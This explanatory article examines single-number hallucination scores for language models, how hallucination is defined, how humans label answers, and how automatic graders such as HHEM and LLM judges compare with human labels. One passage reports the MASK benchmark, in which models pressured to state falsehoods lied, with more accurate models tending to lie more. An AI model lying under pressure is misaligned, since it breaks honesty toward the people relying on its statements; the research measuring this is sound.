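# Single-number hallucination scores for language models, and how well they track the truth

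## What a hallucination score measures

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Some of what they write is fluent and specific but wrong, and researchers call these statements hallucinations. A hallucination score is an attempt to measure the problem with one number, either for a single answer or for a whole model. Leaderboards rank models by these scores, and software uses them to decide which answers to withhold.

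Even a single question can be difficult to score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, illustrates its grading with this example: what is the higher heating value of coal coke (roughly, the heat a ton gives off when burned), in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place? The reference answer is 24.8. A model that replies "24.8" is correct. The reply "25" is accurate but less precise than the question asked for, and is graded as partly correct. A model might also state flatly that the answer is "28.0", which is wrong, or say that it is not certain without checking a reliable table.

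Any single-number measure has to decide how to score each of these replies, and Jackson and colleagues publish three that do so differently. Accuracy counts "24.8" as correct and treats the other replies as equal failures. Their Omniscience Index, which runs from -100 to 100, adds a point for "24.8", subtracts one for "28.0", and gives zero for "25" or an admission of ignorance. Their hallucination rate excludes correct answers and gives the share of the remaining replies that are like "28.0". If a model answered four questions and gave one reply of each kind, its accuracy would be 25%, its index 0 and its hallucination rate 33%. Which of these is the sensible summary depends on who is using it. An engineer making a rough estimate would accept "25", and would much rather get "I'm not certain" than "28.0".

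People still want a single number, and they have decent reasons. Someone running a product has to decide for each answer whether to show it, send it for checking or look up more documents. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) lists these as the practical uses of answer-level scores. Someone buying a model has to pick one from dozens. Developers want to know whether the new model is better than the old one, and they want to tell the public. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), for example, presents "significantly fewer hallucinations" as an advance of GPT-5. However, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers in effect optimise for their scores throughout development, down to the choice of data and architecture,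 so a badly chosen score eventually changes the models themselves.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact, whereas an error is any wrong output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as a special case of errors. A misspelt greeting, for example, is an error but not a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as a hallucination only if the output implies something false about the world. A software agent that claims to have clicked a button that isn't on a web page has hallucinated, while one that understands the page correctly but chooses a poor action has made a planning mistake.

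A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. An abstention makes no claim, true or false, so a score that doesn't count abstentions separately will reward or penalize them by accident.

The phrase "false or unsupported" obscures the biggest disagreement in the field, which is about what to check a claim against. An answer is factual if it agrees with the world and faithful if it agrees with a supplied source text. Most faithful answers are also factual, because most supplied sources are broadly right, but an answer that repeats an error from its source is faithful without being factual.

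Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, publishes a detector that compares an answer with a source text. The page for Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation model* gives an example in which the source is "The capital of France is Berlin" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris". The answer is true but the source does not support it, and the page describes this case as "factual but hallucinated". If the answer had instead repeated the source's claim that the capital is Berlin, it would be false but faithful to the source, and a detector of this kind should pass it if it works as intended.

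A true answer can also count as a hallucination without contradicting anything. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a user asking who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The model names the author correctly and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be accurate but is not in the reference text. Under a strict faithfulness rule, the whole reply counts as hallucinated.

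The source-based meaning is the older one. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers first used the word for translations disconnected from the source sentence, and summarisation researchers adopted it for summaries that go beyond the document. It later came to cover any untrue statement. Both meanings remain in use, and writers often don't specify which they mean. Liu and colleagues give a model a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and ask where he lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open question answering might call it correct.

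A model's output can also be checked against a third source, its own training data. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose reserving "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with either the supplied text or the training data, and treating factuality as a separate problem. In their example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 for the most recent Summer Olympics, and it says Tokyo. The answer is wrong because it is out of date, but it matches the training data, so by their definition it is not a hallucination. A survey, *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), also checks against the training data, and counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in that data supports it.

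Bang and colleagues argue for the split on practical grounds, because the two problems need different repairs. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure prevents fabrication but adds no knowledge, while connecting it to up-to-date documents does add knowledge. That seems right as advice to developers, but for a user the Tokyo answer is wrong whatever its cause, and a score built on this definition won't count it as a hallucination. Outsiders also rarely know what a model's training data contained, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

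Two benchmarks can both report an "extrinsic hallucination rate" but count different things, because researchers define "extrinsic" differently. Alansari and Luqman use it for output that adds something the supplied text cannot confirm, like the 1797 manuscript, while Bang and colleagues use it for output inconsistent with the training data. Nearly everyone uses "intrinsic" for a hallucination that conflicts with the supplied text.

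Liu and colleagues let anyone reporting hallucinations choose the reference for truth (a document, a database, the official list of Nobel laureates), but ask them to state what it is, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. Claims that the rules cannot settle are marked "unknown" and do not count as hallucinations. The proposal leaves plenty to argue about, such as how to divide a long answer into claims, and Liu and colleagues accept that the choice of which source takes precedence may be subjective. But it does show that a statement like "this technique reduces hallucinations by 40%" is incomplete unless it specifies the reference used to count them.

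### One answer or a whole model

People use "hallucination score" for both answer scores and model scores. An answer score is meant to show how likely a single answer is to be right or wrong. A model score summarises a model's behaviour over a whole test set. The shared name causes a lot of confusion, partly because model scores are often built from answer scores.

Vectara's hallucination detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. According to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, 0 indicates hallucination and 1 indicates factual consistency. For its public leaderboard, Vectara has each language model summarise a fixed, unpublished set of articles, runs HHEM on every summary, and counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The percentage of such summaries is the model's hallucination rate. Unlike with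 HHEM scores, lower is better, so the model with the lowest rate ranks first.

HHEM's number is a trust score, an answer score where high means probably right and low means suspected hallucination. On other answer scores a high number is the warning, as with the uncertainty scores that Agnimo and colleagues study. These estimate how unsure a model is, for example from the probabilities it gave to its own words or from how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question.

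| Number | What it describes | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score, such as HHEM from Vectara | one answer | the answer may be a hallucination |
| Uncertainty score, such as those that Agnimo and colleagues test | one answer | the answer is probably sound |
| Hallucination rate | a model | few hallucinations, on that test's way of counting |
| Omniscience Index from Jackson and colleagues | a model | many wrong answers compared with right ones |

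Whether low scores track truthfulness is therefore two questions. The first is whether answers with low trust scores turn out to be false. The second is whether models with low hallucination rates give true answers.

HHEM, which checks a response against a source text, gives the true answer "Paris" a low score because the source says Berlin. Vectara's *Hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive* defines a response as hallucinated when the supplied text does not support it, but then labels everything above the threshold "factual", which would include "Berlin". Uncertainty scores have a different problem, because a model can be confident and wrong. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 of these scores on three fairly small and now old open models, and found that the link with hallucination varied widely between tasks and was often weak.

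In OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini to only 26%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from abstention, which rose from 1% of questions to 52%, while the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 24% to 22%. The change still benefits users, because when gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right about 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. But more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, which the 26% figure does not show.

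The same percentage can also mean different things on different tests, because they divide by different totals. OpenAI divides the number of wrong answers by all the questions, while Jackson and colleagues divide it by the questions the model did not answer correctly. They report a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the lower rates among the models they tested in 2025. Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly, so it answered roughly 22% of the whole set wrongly. It gave more wrong answers than correct ones despite its relatively low hallucination rate.

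### Truthful, honest, trustworthy

Announcements about hallucination tend to use "truthful", "honest" and "trustworthy" interchangeably, but the terms have different meanings. A model is truthful if what it says is true. It is honest if it says what it internally represents as true, so an honest model can be mistaken. It is trustworthy if it is reliable enough for a given purpose.

The distinction between truthfulness and honesty goes back at least to *Truthful AI* (2021), which defines a truthful system as one that mostly avoids falsehoods and an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. It also describes negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Many hallucinations would fit that description. Usage still varies, however. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation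 Models* (2025) includes factual accuracy in its definition of honesty, so when someone claims that a model is "more honest", readers need to check which sense the writer means.

An ordinary hallucination test compares a model's output with facts or with a document. As *Representation Engineering* (2023) observes of truthfulness tests in general, this comparison cannot distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it but says something else, because both get the question wrong.

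Separating dishonesty from error takes a different experiment. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first put a model under pressure to state something false, for instance by asking for text where the truth would be inconvenient. They then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They record a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, and an inaccuracy if the belief contradicts the facts. Among the 30 models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, none was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (-0.60). The prompts were written to provoke lying, so the results don't show how often models lie in everyday use. But they are good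 evidence against inferring honesty from a factual score, since the more accurate models on this test, if anything, lied more.

Consistent answers may not be enough to show that a model holds a belief. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that whether models really believe anything is an open question, and use consistency as a working definition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious, calling the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Under either approach, a hallucination score does not show what the model believes. It usually measures truthfulness at most, and a pure faithfulness score does not measure truthfulness either.

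A hallucination score is an even less direct measure of trustworthiness, which depends on how much harm a mistake does. Kalai and colleagues compare a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Each adds one to the count of hallucinations. They also note that when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, as in the Omniscience Index, guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may be tolerable for a student checking homework, who can look the answer up afterwards, but it is far too low for an elevator sign, where overstating the limit is also much worse than understating it.

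## Labelling answers by hand

To test a hallucination score, someone first has to decide which answers are hallucinated. Usually people called annotators read and check each answer, then record a verdict, called a label. Researchers generally choose questions and collect answers, write a rule for judging them, recruit annotators and have them label the answers independently, then settle the annotators' disagreements and report how often they agreed. Choices made during this process can double or halve the final hallucination rate.

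*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) introduces a dataset of the same name, with 827 questions in Arabic on subjects from health and religion to grammar. Seventeen models answered every question, and annotators labelled all 14,059 answers by hand.

### Choosing the questions

Alansari and Luqman began with 1,500 questions. Contributors wrote most of them and were told to look for names, numbers, rare knowledge, common false beliefs and questions with no answer. The researchers removed 347 that were unclear, duplicated or badly sourced, ran the other 1,153 through all 17 models, and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more to the same patterns, with false premises, numerical traps and obscure cultural terms. A typical one is "When did Saudi Arabia gain independence from colonial rule?"

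This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the resulting scores don't estimate how often models mislead people who ask ordinary questions. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, at 25%, and Noon, a small Arabic model, had the highest, at 85%. The filter also discarded questions that only one or two models got wrong, so that part of the test understates the errors of a model with unusual weaknesses.

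The choice of questions can affect the measured hallucination rate more than the choice of model. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) drew 300 questions at random from three standard English sets, put them to three small open models, and judged all 900 answers by one rule. The hallucination rate ranged from 38% to 51% across models and from 30% to 72% across question sets. It was highest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Valjakka and colleagues therefore call their collection a diagnostic set and don't treat its rates as estimates of how common hallucination is.

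### Writing the rule

The rule tells annotators what to do with each kind of answer. These are the instructions for HalluScore:

| The answer... | Label |
|---|---|
| contradicts verified facts | factual hallucination |
| invents a fact in reply to an ambiguous or unanswerable question | factual hallucination |
| uses phrases like "many people believe" | factual hallucination |
| misinterprets the question | faithfulness hallucination |
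| admits ignorance, or points out that the question has no answer | no hallucination |
| is cautious | no hallucination |
| is clumsily worded but correct | no hallucination |
| is otherwise sound but partly inaccurate | no hallucination, with the false passage recorded |

"Faithfulness" here means sticking to the question, since the models had no source text. A hedged wrong answer counts as an error, not a hallucination. "No hallucination" therefore covers correct answers, refusals and hedged mistakes, so GPT-5's 25% hallucination rate does not mean that it answered the other 75% correctly.

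Some of the instructions also conflict. One HalluScore question asks who said that the people dearest to him are those who point out his faults. The reference answer, which annotators check replies against, is Omar bin Al-Khattab, and the accompanying explanation adds only that the quotation is "historically attributed" to him. If a model replied that many people believe Omar said it, an annotator could call the reply cautious and pass it, or apply the "many people believe" instruction and mark it as a hallucination. That instruction is presumably meant to catch models that repeat popular myths, but as worded it also covers replies like this one.

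How to count partly inaccurate answers is a bigger choice. Alansari and Luqman pass them and report them separately as partial hallucinations. They print the rates as percentages no higher than 0.04%, which can't be right, because one answer out of 827 is 0.12%. The figures are probably proportions, which would make the highest about 4%. Counting these answers as hallucinations would then raise Grok 4's factual hallucination rate from 65% to about 69%. Passing them tends to favour models that elaborate, such as Claude Opus, whose answers averaged 25 words and had a partial rate of about 3% if the figures are proportions.

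Other researchers take the opposite view. Valjakka and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if any claim in it contradicts the reference answer, or if any specific claim in it (a date, a name, a number) is false, even when the main answer is right. Annotators check the reference first and consult outside sources only when it doesn't settle a claim. True additions are allowed, so the model that added the year Jane Austen finished the manuscript of *Pride and Prejudice* would not be penalized if the year was correct. HalluTruthQA, a second Arabic dataset, has 4,000 answers labelled under a similarly strict rule, in which one false date or misattributed quotation makes the whole answer a hallucination.

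The hallucination rate can depend heavily on which answers count as hallucinations. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and annotators label 60 answers correct, 15 confidently wrong, 10 wrong but hedged, 5 right except for one false detail, and 10 refusals. If only confident falsehoods count, as in HalluScore, the rate is 15%. If any falsehood counts, it is 30%. If the labels only distinguish fully correct answers from all others, the refusals count too and the rate is 40%.

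The rule can also change which of two models looks better. Model A in the table is the one just described. Model B gives 55 correct answers, 18 confident falsehoods, 2 hedged mistakes and 25 refusals.

| What counts as a hallucination | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| only confident falsehoods | 15% | 18% | A |
| any falsehood | 30% | 20% | B |
| any falsehood or refusal | 40% | 45% | A |

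Nobody has made a mistake in any of these rows. It is safest for dataset builders to have annotators record the five categories and leave the yes-or-no question for later, since anyone can then compute the rate they need. HalluScore allows this only partly. Readers can use its recorded false passages to add the partly inaccurate answers back in, but they can't tell a hedged mistake from a correct answer, because both are labelled 0.

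### Recruiting annotators and settling disagreements

Most projects use very few annotators. Two people labelled the answers for the HalluScore-based competition described in *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026). Valjakka and colleagues had one person label all 900 of their answers and a second person independently label 300 of them as a check. Annotators are often trained. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual dataset of deliberately altered texts, they attended a training session and worked from a protocol that defined each type of hallucination with examples.

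Annotators should work without seeing each other's labels or any other verdict on the answer. An annotator who knows that a detector has flagged an answer will look harder for a mistake, and may find one that isn't there. *CrossHallu* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of an expert fluent in Arabic and English. It guarded against this bias by showing the expert only the question, the reference answer and the response to be labelled.

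When annotators disagree, someone has to choose the final label. The *Halluverse-M^3* annotators discussed each disputed case until they reached a consensus. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), three trained annotators labelled real users' conversations and the lead annotator decided the disputed ones. HalluTruthQA's organisers sent disputes to an expert in the subject. Discussion can turn up evidence that one annotator missed, but the more stubborn person may prevail, and a lead annotator's ruling is still one person's opinion. An expert seems the better choice when the dispute is about facts. When the annotators have read the rule differently, researchers need to rewrite the rule and relabel the affected answers. With any of these methods, they have to calculate agreement from the labels given before any discussion, because afterwards it will be close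 to 100%.

### Cohen's kappa

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which two annotators gave the same label. When hallucinations are rare this flatters them, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

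Chance agreement is the agreement the annotators would reach if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 answers. Both flag the same 5 as hallucinated, each flags 5 more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 85. They agree on 90% of the answers. But each flags 10% and passes 90%, so by chance they would both flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9), for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The low figure is fair, because the annotators agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged. If one annotator had flagged 10 answers and the other none, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.

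*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports this problem with three language models acting as annotators. In one category they agreed on a high percentage of cases, but kappa was low because the data were so lopsided. The paper cites 0.60 as a customary minimum for strong agreement between people.

Kappa has its own weakness, since it depends on how common hallucinations are. If the two annotators had both flagged 45 answers, both passed 45 and disagreed on 10, their agreement would still have been 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80. Some researchers therefore also report a coefficient called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.88 for the first example, where kappa was 0.44. *CrossHallu* reports 0.82 for both coefficients and takes this as evidence that the balance of the labels has not distorted the result. But the researchers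 had picked a sample in which GPT-4o had labelled half the answers as hallucinated, and on an evenly split sample the two coefficients are almost the same whatever the quality of the labels.

For HalluScore, Alansari and colleagues computed kappa separately for each of the 17 models' answers and got very high values, from 0.940 to 0.977. *Halluverse-M^3* reports an average of 0.83, and Valjakka and colleagues report 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.88. Given how often Valjakka and colleagues' annotators flagged answers, a kappa of 0.81 means they agreed on roughly 90% of the answers, so about one label in ten might have been different with the other annotator. HalluScore's values are probably higher partly because its answers were easier to label. The prompt asked the models to be brief (GPT-5 averaged eight words), and the annotators had a verified answer to compare with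 each reply.

A high kappa shows that annotators applied a rule consistently, but it doesn't show whether the rule captures truth. HalluTruthQA also has a high kappa, 0.92, and its annotators applied the opposite rule to partly inaccurate answers. An answer that is right except for one wrong date would get opposite labels in the two datasets, with near-perfect agreement in each. The competition's organisers nevertheless pooled the two for training. Kappa can't detect shared mistakes either. If the reference answer is wrong, two careful annotators will both mark a correct reply as false, and their agreement will go up.

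*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) provides some evidence that settled labels contain errors. It examined cases where language models disagreed with human labels on summaries, including labels set by a majority vote of several experts. The models gave reasons and marked the words they classed as hallucinated, and the people who adjudicated the conflicts sided with the models in most cases. The models may have detected details that the annotators missed, but the adjudicators saw the models' arguments before deciding. The paper acknowledges that this can sway them, and blind labelling is meant to prevent such influence. The paper also attributes part of the conflict to people having different ideas of what a hallucination is.

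### Bringing in experts

Annotators who know the subject catch more, but they are expensive and need to be involved early. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) report learning this from their own project at the University of California, Berkeley, for which they wrote 64 questions about voting procedures and medical complaints. A political consultant with a doctorate in political science helped write both the voting questions and their answers. For medicine, the researchers wrote the questions themselves from public resources, and a physician supplied only the answers. They then collected answers to the same questions from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model at the time.

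An automatic evaluator scored both the experts' answers and the model's. Its "total hallucination score" takes the number of fact-like claims per 100 words, then subtracts references to real-world evidence and any wording that marks the text as fictional. A higher score is supposed to mean more hallucination. On voting, the consultant's answers scored 9.2 and the model's 11.0. On medicine the order flipped, with the physician at about 14.9 and the model at about 3.2. When the researchers pressed the physician to name a source, he replied "med school". He had made many claims and cited nothing, because doctors don't cite sources to patients.

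Norman and colleagues conclude that hallucination measures lack validity when experts are missing from the early stages of building a dataset. The case study can't really establish that, because it used one expert in each field and a score that doesn't measure whether a claim is true. The consultant was involved from the start, yet his answers still scored 9.2, even though the researchers treat them as true. The episode does support asking an expert what a good answer looks like before deciding what to count. A doctor consulted at that point could have warned the researchers that counting citations would penalise doctors.

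Their written definition has a similar problem. It classes a statement as a hallucination if it lacks qualifying language and an expert judges it incoherent, false or unverified, and a statement can be unverified simply because it cites no source. A model that repeated one of the physician's firmer answers word for word could therefore count as hallucinating even though the answer was right.

Norman and colleagues put expert time at several hundred dollars an hour and argue that this is small next to the cost of training a model. An expert's answers also remain useful for testing later models until the science or the law changes. That is a good argument for sharing expert-written questions and reference answers, but it is weaker for labels, because somebody has to read each new model's answers.

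### Facts that annotators cannot check

Even an expert has to look most things up. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at the Swedish university KTH, tried to avoid this by testing models on facts about himself. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he asked each model for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements. Of the 33 models in his full ranking, 13 made none, while the worst made at least ten. Two models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, and Grok 4 falsely listed photography among his interests. An outside annotator could perhaps have found his birth year, but could hardly have confirmed that he has no interest in photography.

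Monperrus calls this "perfect" ground truth, and for birth dates and degrees it nearly is. But others can't easily check his labels, and because he was the only annotator, agreement between annotators can't be measured. Some labels are also matters of judgment. For example, he counts it as an error when a model credits him with a tool that his former students built. He reports eight errors for GPT-4 in the text but seven in the ranking. He used one prompt per model and counted errors without adjusting for length, so a model can do well by saying little. The shortest biography, from gpt-5-nano, had no errors, while the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long and had the most. Another model replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which Monperrus accepts as correct but treats as a different kind of failure.

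For most other obscure facts, annotators have nobody like Monperrus to ask. HalluScore includes a question about the year the singers Mohammed Abdu and Umm Kulthum performed together, and the reference answer is that they never did. An annotator can confirm a concert from one newspaper report, but can confirm that none took place only by trusting that the record is complete. If an answer contains a claim that no source mentions, the annotator can label it false or unsupported, or set it aside, and these choices lead to different hallucination rates.

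Researchers usually leave out disputed facts. Alansari and Luqman excluded questions on which reliable sources conflict, along with matters of opinion and anything with weak references. They dropped law because it differs so much between Arab countries. These exclusions make labels more consistent and probably contribute to the high kappa. But they also prevent the dataset from showing how models behave on contested questions, where people may find it especially hard to judge an answer for themselves.

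A correct label can become wrong when the facts change. HalluScore asks for the rate of value-added tax in Qatar in 2025, and the answer stays fixed because the question names the year. Norman and colleagues ask whether people can register to vote on election day in California, but give no date. If the state changes its law, the reference answer will be wrong, and an annotator who relies on it will mark up-to-date answers as hallucinations.

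## Replacing human labels with an automatic grader

Annotators read 14,059 answers by hand for HalluScore, which is too much work to repeat for every new model. Researchers usually use a grader instead, a program or language model that assigns the labels in place of a person. Graders are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes, which carry over into any hallucination rate computed from their labels.

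### How graders work

The simplest graders count shared words. ROUGE, originally a tool for evaluating summaries, compares an answer with a reference answer. Its common variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It calculates the fraction of each text that this sequence makes up, then combines the two fractions into a score between 0 and 1.

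Suppose the reference is "The capital of France is Paris". The answer "The capital of France is Berlin" matches five of the six words and gets a ROUGE score of 0.83, while "Paris" matches only one and scores 0.29. A grader that accepts scores above 0.5 would mark the false answer correct and the true one wrong. Such labels have made some hallucination detectors look better than they are.

Entailment classifiers predict whether a source supports a claim. They are language models, usually small ones, trained on pairs of texts in which the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. One example is Vectara's HHEM. The OECD's catalogue describes a version that Vectara built by training DeBERTa-v3-base, a small Microsoft model, on entailment data and then on summaries. HHEM takes the source and the answer together as input and produces its trust score, for which Vectara recommends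 a threshold of 0.5. A classifier like this can accept a paraphrase that ROUGE would reject for sharing few words with the source. But it needs a source, and it checks only whether the answer is faithful to that source.

A language model can also act as a judge. Researchers give it the question, the answer, grading instructions and usually a reference or source, and it writes a verdict. The judge in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chooses from five options: the answer gives part of the reference information, all of it, or all of it and more; the answer disagrees with the reference; or the differences don't matter. Disagreement counts as a hallucination, and so does "all of it and more", even when the extra material is consistent with the reference. An answer that correctly added the year Jane Austen finished her manuscript could therefore be counted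 as a hallucination. A judge's prompt is a labelling rule like those annotators follow, and small changes to it can change the hallucination rate.

### Which graders agree with people

Kulkarni and colleagues tested six types of metric on four datasets and 37 language models. But they compared the metrics with human judgment on only two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, which already had labelled replies. Those replies came from older systems such as GPT-2, T5 and ChatGPT, not from the 37 models. The judge listed as GPT-4 in the paper is gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The comparison also leaves out ROUGE.

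The judge agreed best with people, averaging 0.74 over five sets of replies. A factual-consistency metric from the UniEval suite came last at 0.50, which Kulkarni and colleagues give as the chance level. But their main table mixes two measures that aren't comparable. Graders that give a yes-or-no verdict get a weighted F1. This combines the share of hallucinations a grader catches with the share of its flags that are right, does the same for sound replies, and averages the two results, weighted by how common each kind of reply is. Graders that give a continuous score get a PR-AUC, which summarises performance over every possible cutoff. An appendix gives weighted F1 for all six graders.

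| Grader | Average in the main table | Average weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | 0.74 (weighted F1) | 0.74 |
| Ensemble of five metrics | 0.72 (PR-AUC) | 0.73 |
| Q², which generates questions from the reply and checks the answers | 0.68 (PR-AUC) | 0.57 |
| Critic, an entailment classifier | 0.67 (weighted F1) | 0.67 |
| K-BERTScore, similarity in meaning to the source | 0.65 (PR-AUC) | 0.66 |
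| UniEval consistency | 0.50 (PR-AUC) | 0.54 |

The judge still ranks first on the common measure, but narrowly, and Q² drops from third to fifth. No grader scores best on every dataset. Critic, trained on dialogue, scores between 0.74 and 0.83 on the three sets of Begin dialogues but about 0.5 on HaluEval. On HaluEval's question-answering replies, Q² scores 0.87 and the judge 0.66.

A respectable F1 doesn't always mean that a grader can detect hallucinations. On one Begin set, the consistency metric scored 0.75 but flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 replies. About 83% of those replies were hallucinated, so a grader that flags everything would be right about 83% of the time. The metric flagged so many partly because Kulkarni and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1. When most replies are hallucinated and the score barely separates them from the good ones, that threshold flags nearly every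 reply.

The metrics also correlated weakly with one another, so the result can depend on which metric a researcher chooses. Google's Gemma models, for example, often declined to answer. They scored poorly on K-BERTScore, because a refusal doesn't resemble the source, but well on Critic and with the judge.

### Summaries that detectors find hard

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FaithBench*, a dataset of summaries that automatic detectors disagree about. They took articles from Vectara's leaderboard, each with summaries by ten language models, and ran five detectors on the summaries, including HHEM and GPT-4o as a judge. They then looked for articles where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, because labeling obvious cases wastes people's time.

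Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspicious passages in each summary. They labelled a passage "unwanted" if it was a clear and unwelcome hallucination, "benign" if the article didn't support it but it was true or reasonable, and "questionable" if people might disagree about it. Each summary received the worst label given to any of its passages. At least two annotators read each summary independently and then discussed it. Their agreement before discussion was sometimes no better than chance, so people also find these cases hard to judge.

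To score detectors on the resulting 750 summaries, Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and the others as sound. They used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags) and specificity (the share of sound summaries that it passes). Guessing at random scores 50% on average, as does flagging everything, whereas a detector can get a high F1 score by flagging everything.

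The best detector, RAGAS, reached 62%. It splits a summary into separate claims, which GPT-4o then checked in this test. GPT-4o judging whole summaries reached 56%, and the open version of HHEM reached 52%. Most detectors erred mainly by passing summaries that contained unwanted hallucinations.

The first preprint of *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is often quoted for a best result of 58%. It covered 660 summaries and didn't include RAGAS. Its best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, fell from 58% to 56% on the later version's larger set. The detectors tested in both versions changed by at most three percentage points, so the later version's higher best result comes from testing more methods, not from any detector improving.

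Detectors that are close to useless on these summaries may still be useful on ordinary ones, because Bao and colleagues deliberately picked summaries on which the five detectors disagreed. When detectors disagree about a summary, some of them must be wrong. HHEM and GPT-4o were among the five, so the selection counts against them in particular.

### FaithJudge

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by researchers at Vectara and several universities, describes a new judge called FaithJudge. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents that a search has found. When FaithJudge grades a summary, its prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article, along with the passages that annotators flagged and the labels they gave. If another model made a similar mistake about the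 article, the judge has the annotators' label for that mistake to compare against.

FaithJudge's examples raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on FaithBench to 84%, from 69% with the best ordinary prompt. With the examples, o3-mini flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). Adding them mainly raised sensitivity and slightly lowered specificity.

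The 84% figure can't be compared directly with the 62%, because Tamber and colleagues left out the 151 summaries labelled benign or questionable. Their paper also reports FaithJudge's verdicts on those summaries. If the questionable ones count as hallucinated and the benign ones as sound, as in the published FaithBench results, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy falls to about 78%. That is still far better than 62%, though the comparison isn't exact because the two papers combine the annotators' labels slightly differently.

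FaithJudge's ranking of the models is also closer to the human ranking. Of the 45 pairs among ten models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order to the human labels, while Vectara's HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. The leaderboard covers more articles than FaithBench, so some of its 16 reversals may come from the different articles rather than from grading errors.

FaithJudge's main limitation is that, to grade a summary, it needs other annotated summaries of the same article. This suits a benchmark with a fixed set of articles, since the annotations can be reused for each new model, but it doesn't help a company whose product summarises a different document for every customer.

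### More recent judges

Language models are now very good at grading short factual answers against a reference. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators on 99% of a sample. The only disagreement was over a wrong, off-topic reply containing the words "I don't know", which GPT-5-mini labelled a refusal and the annotators labelled incorrect. GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview all gave the same verdict on about 98% of answers.

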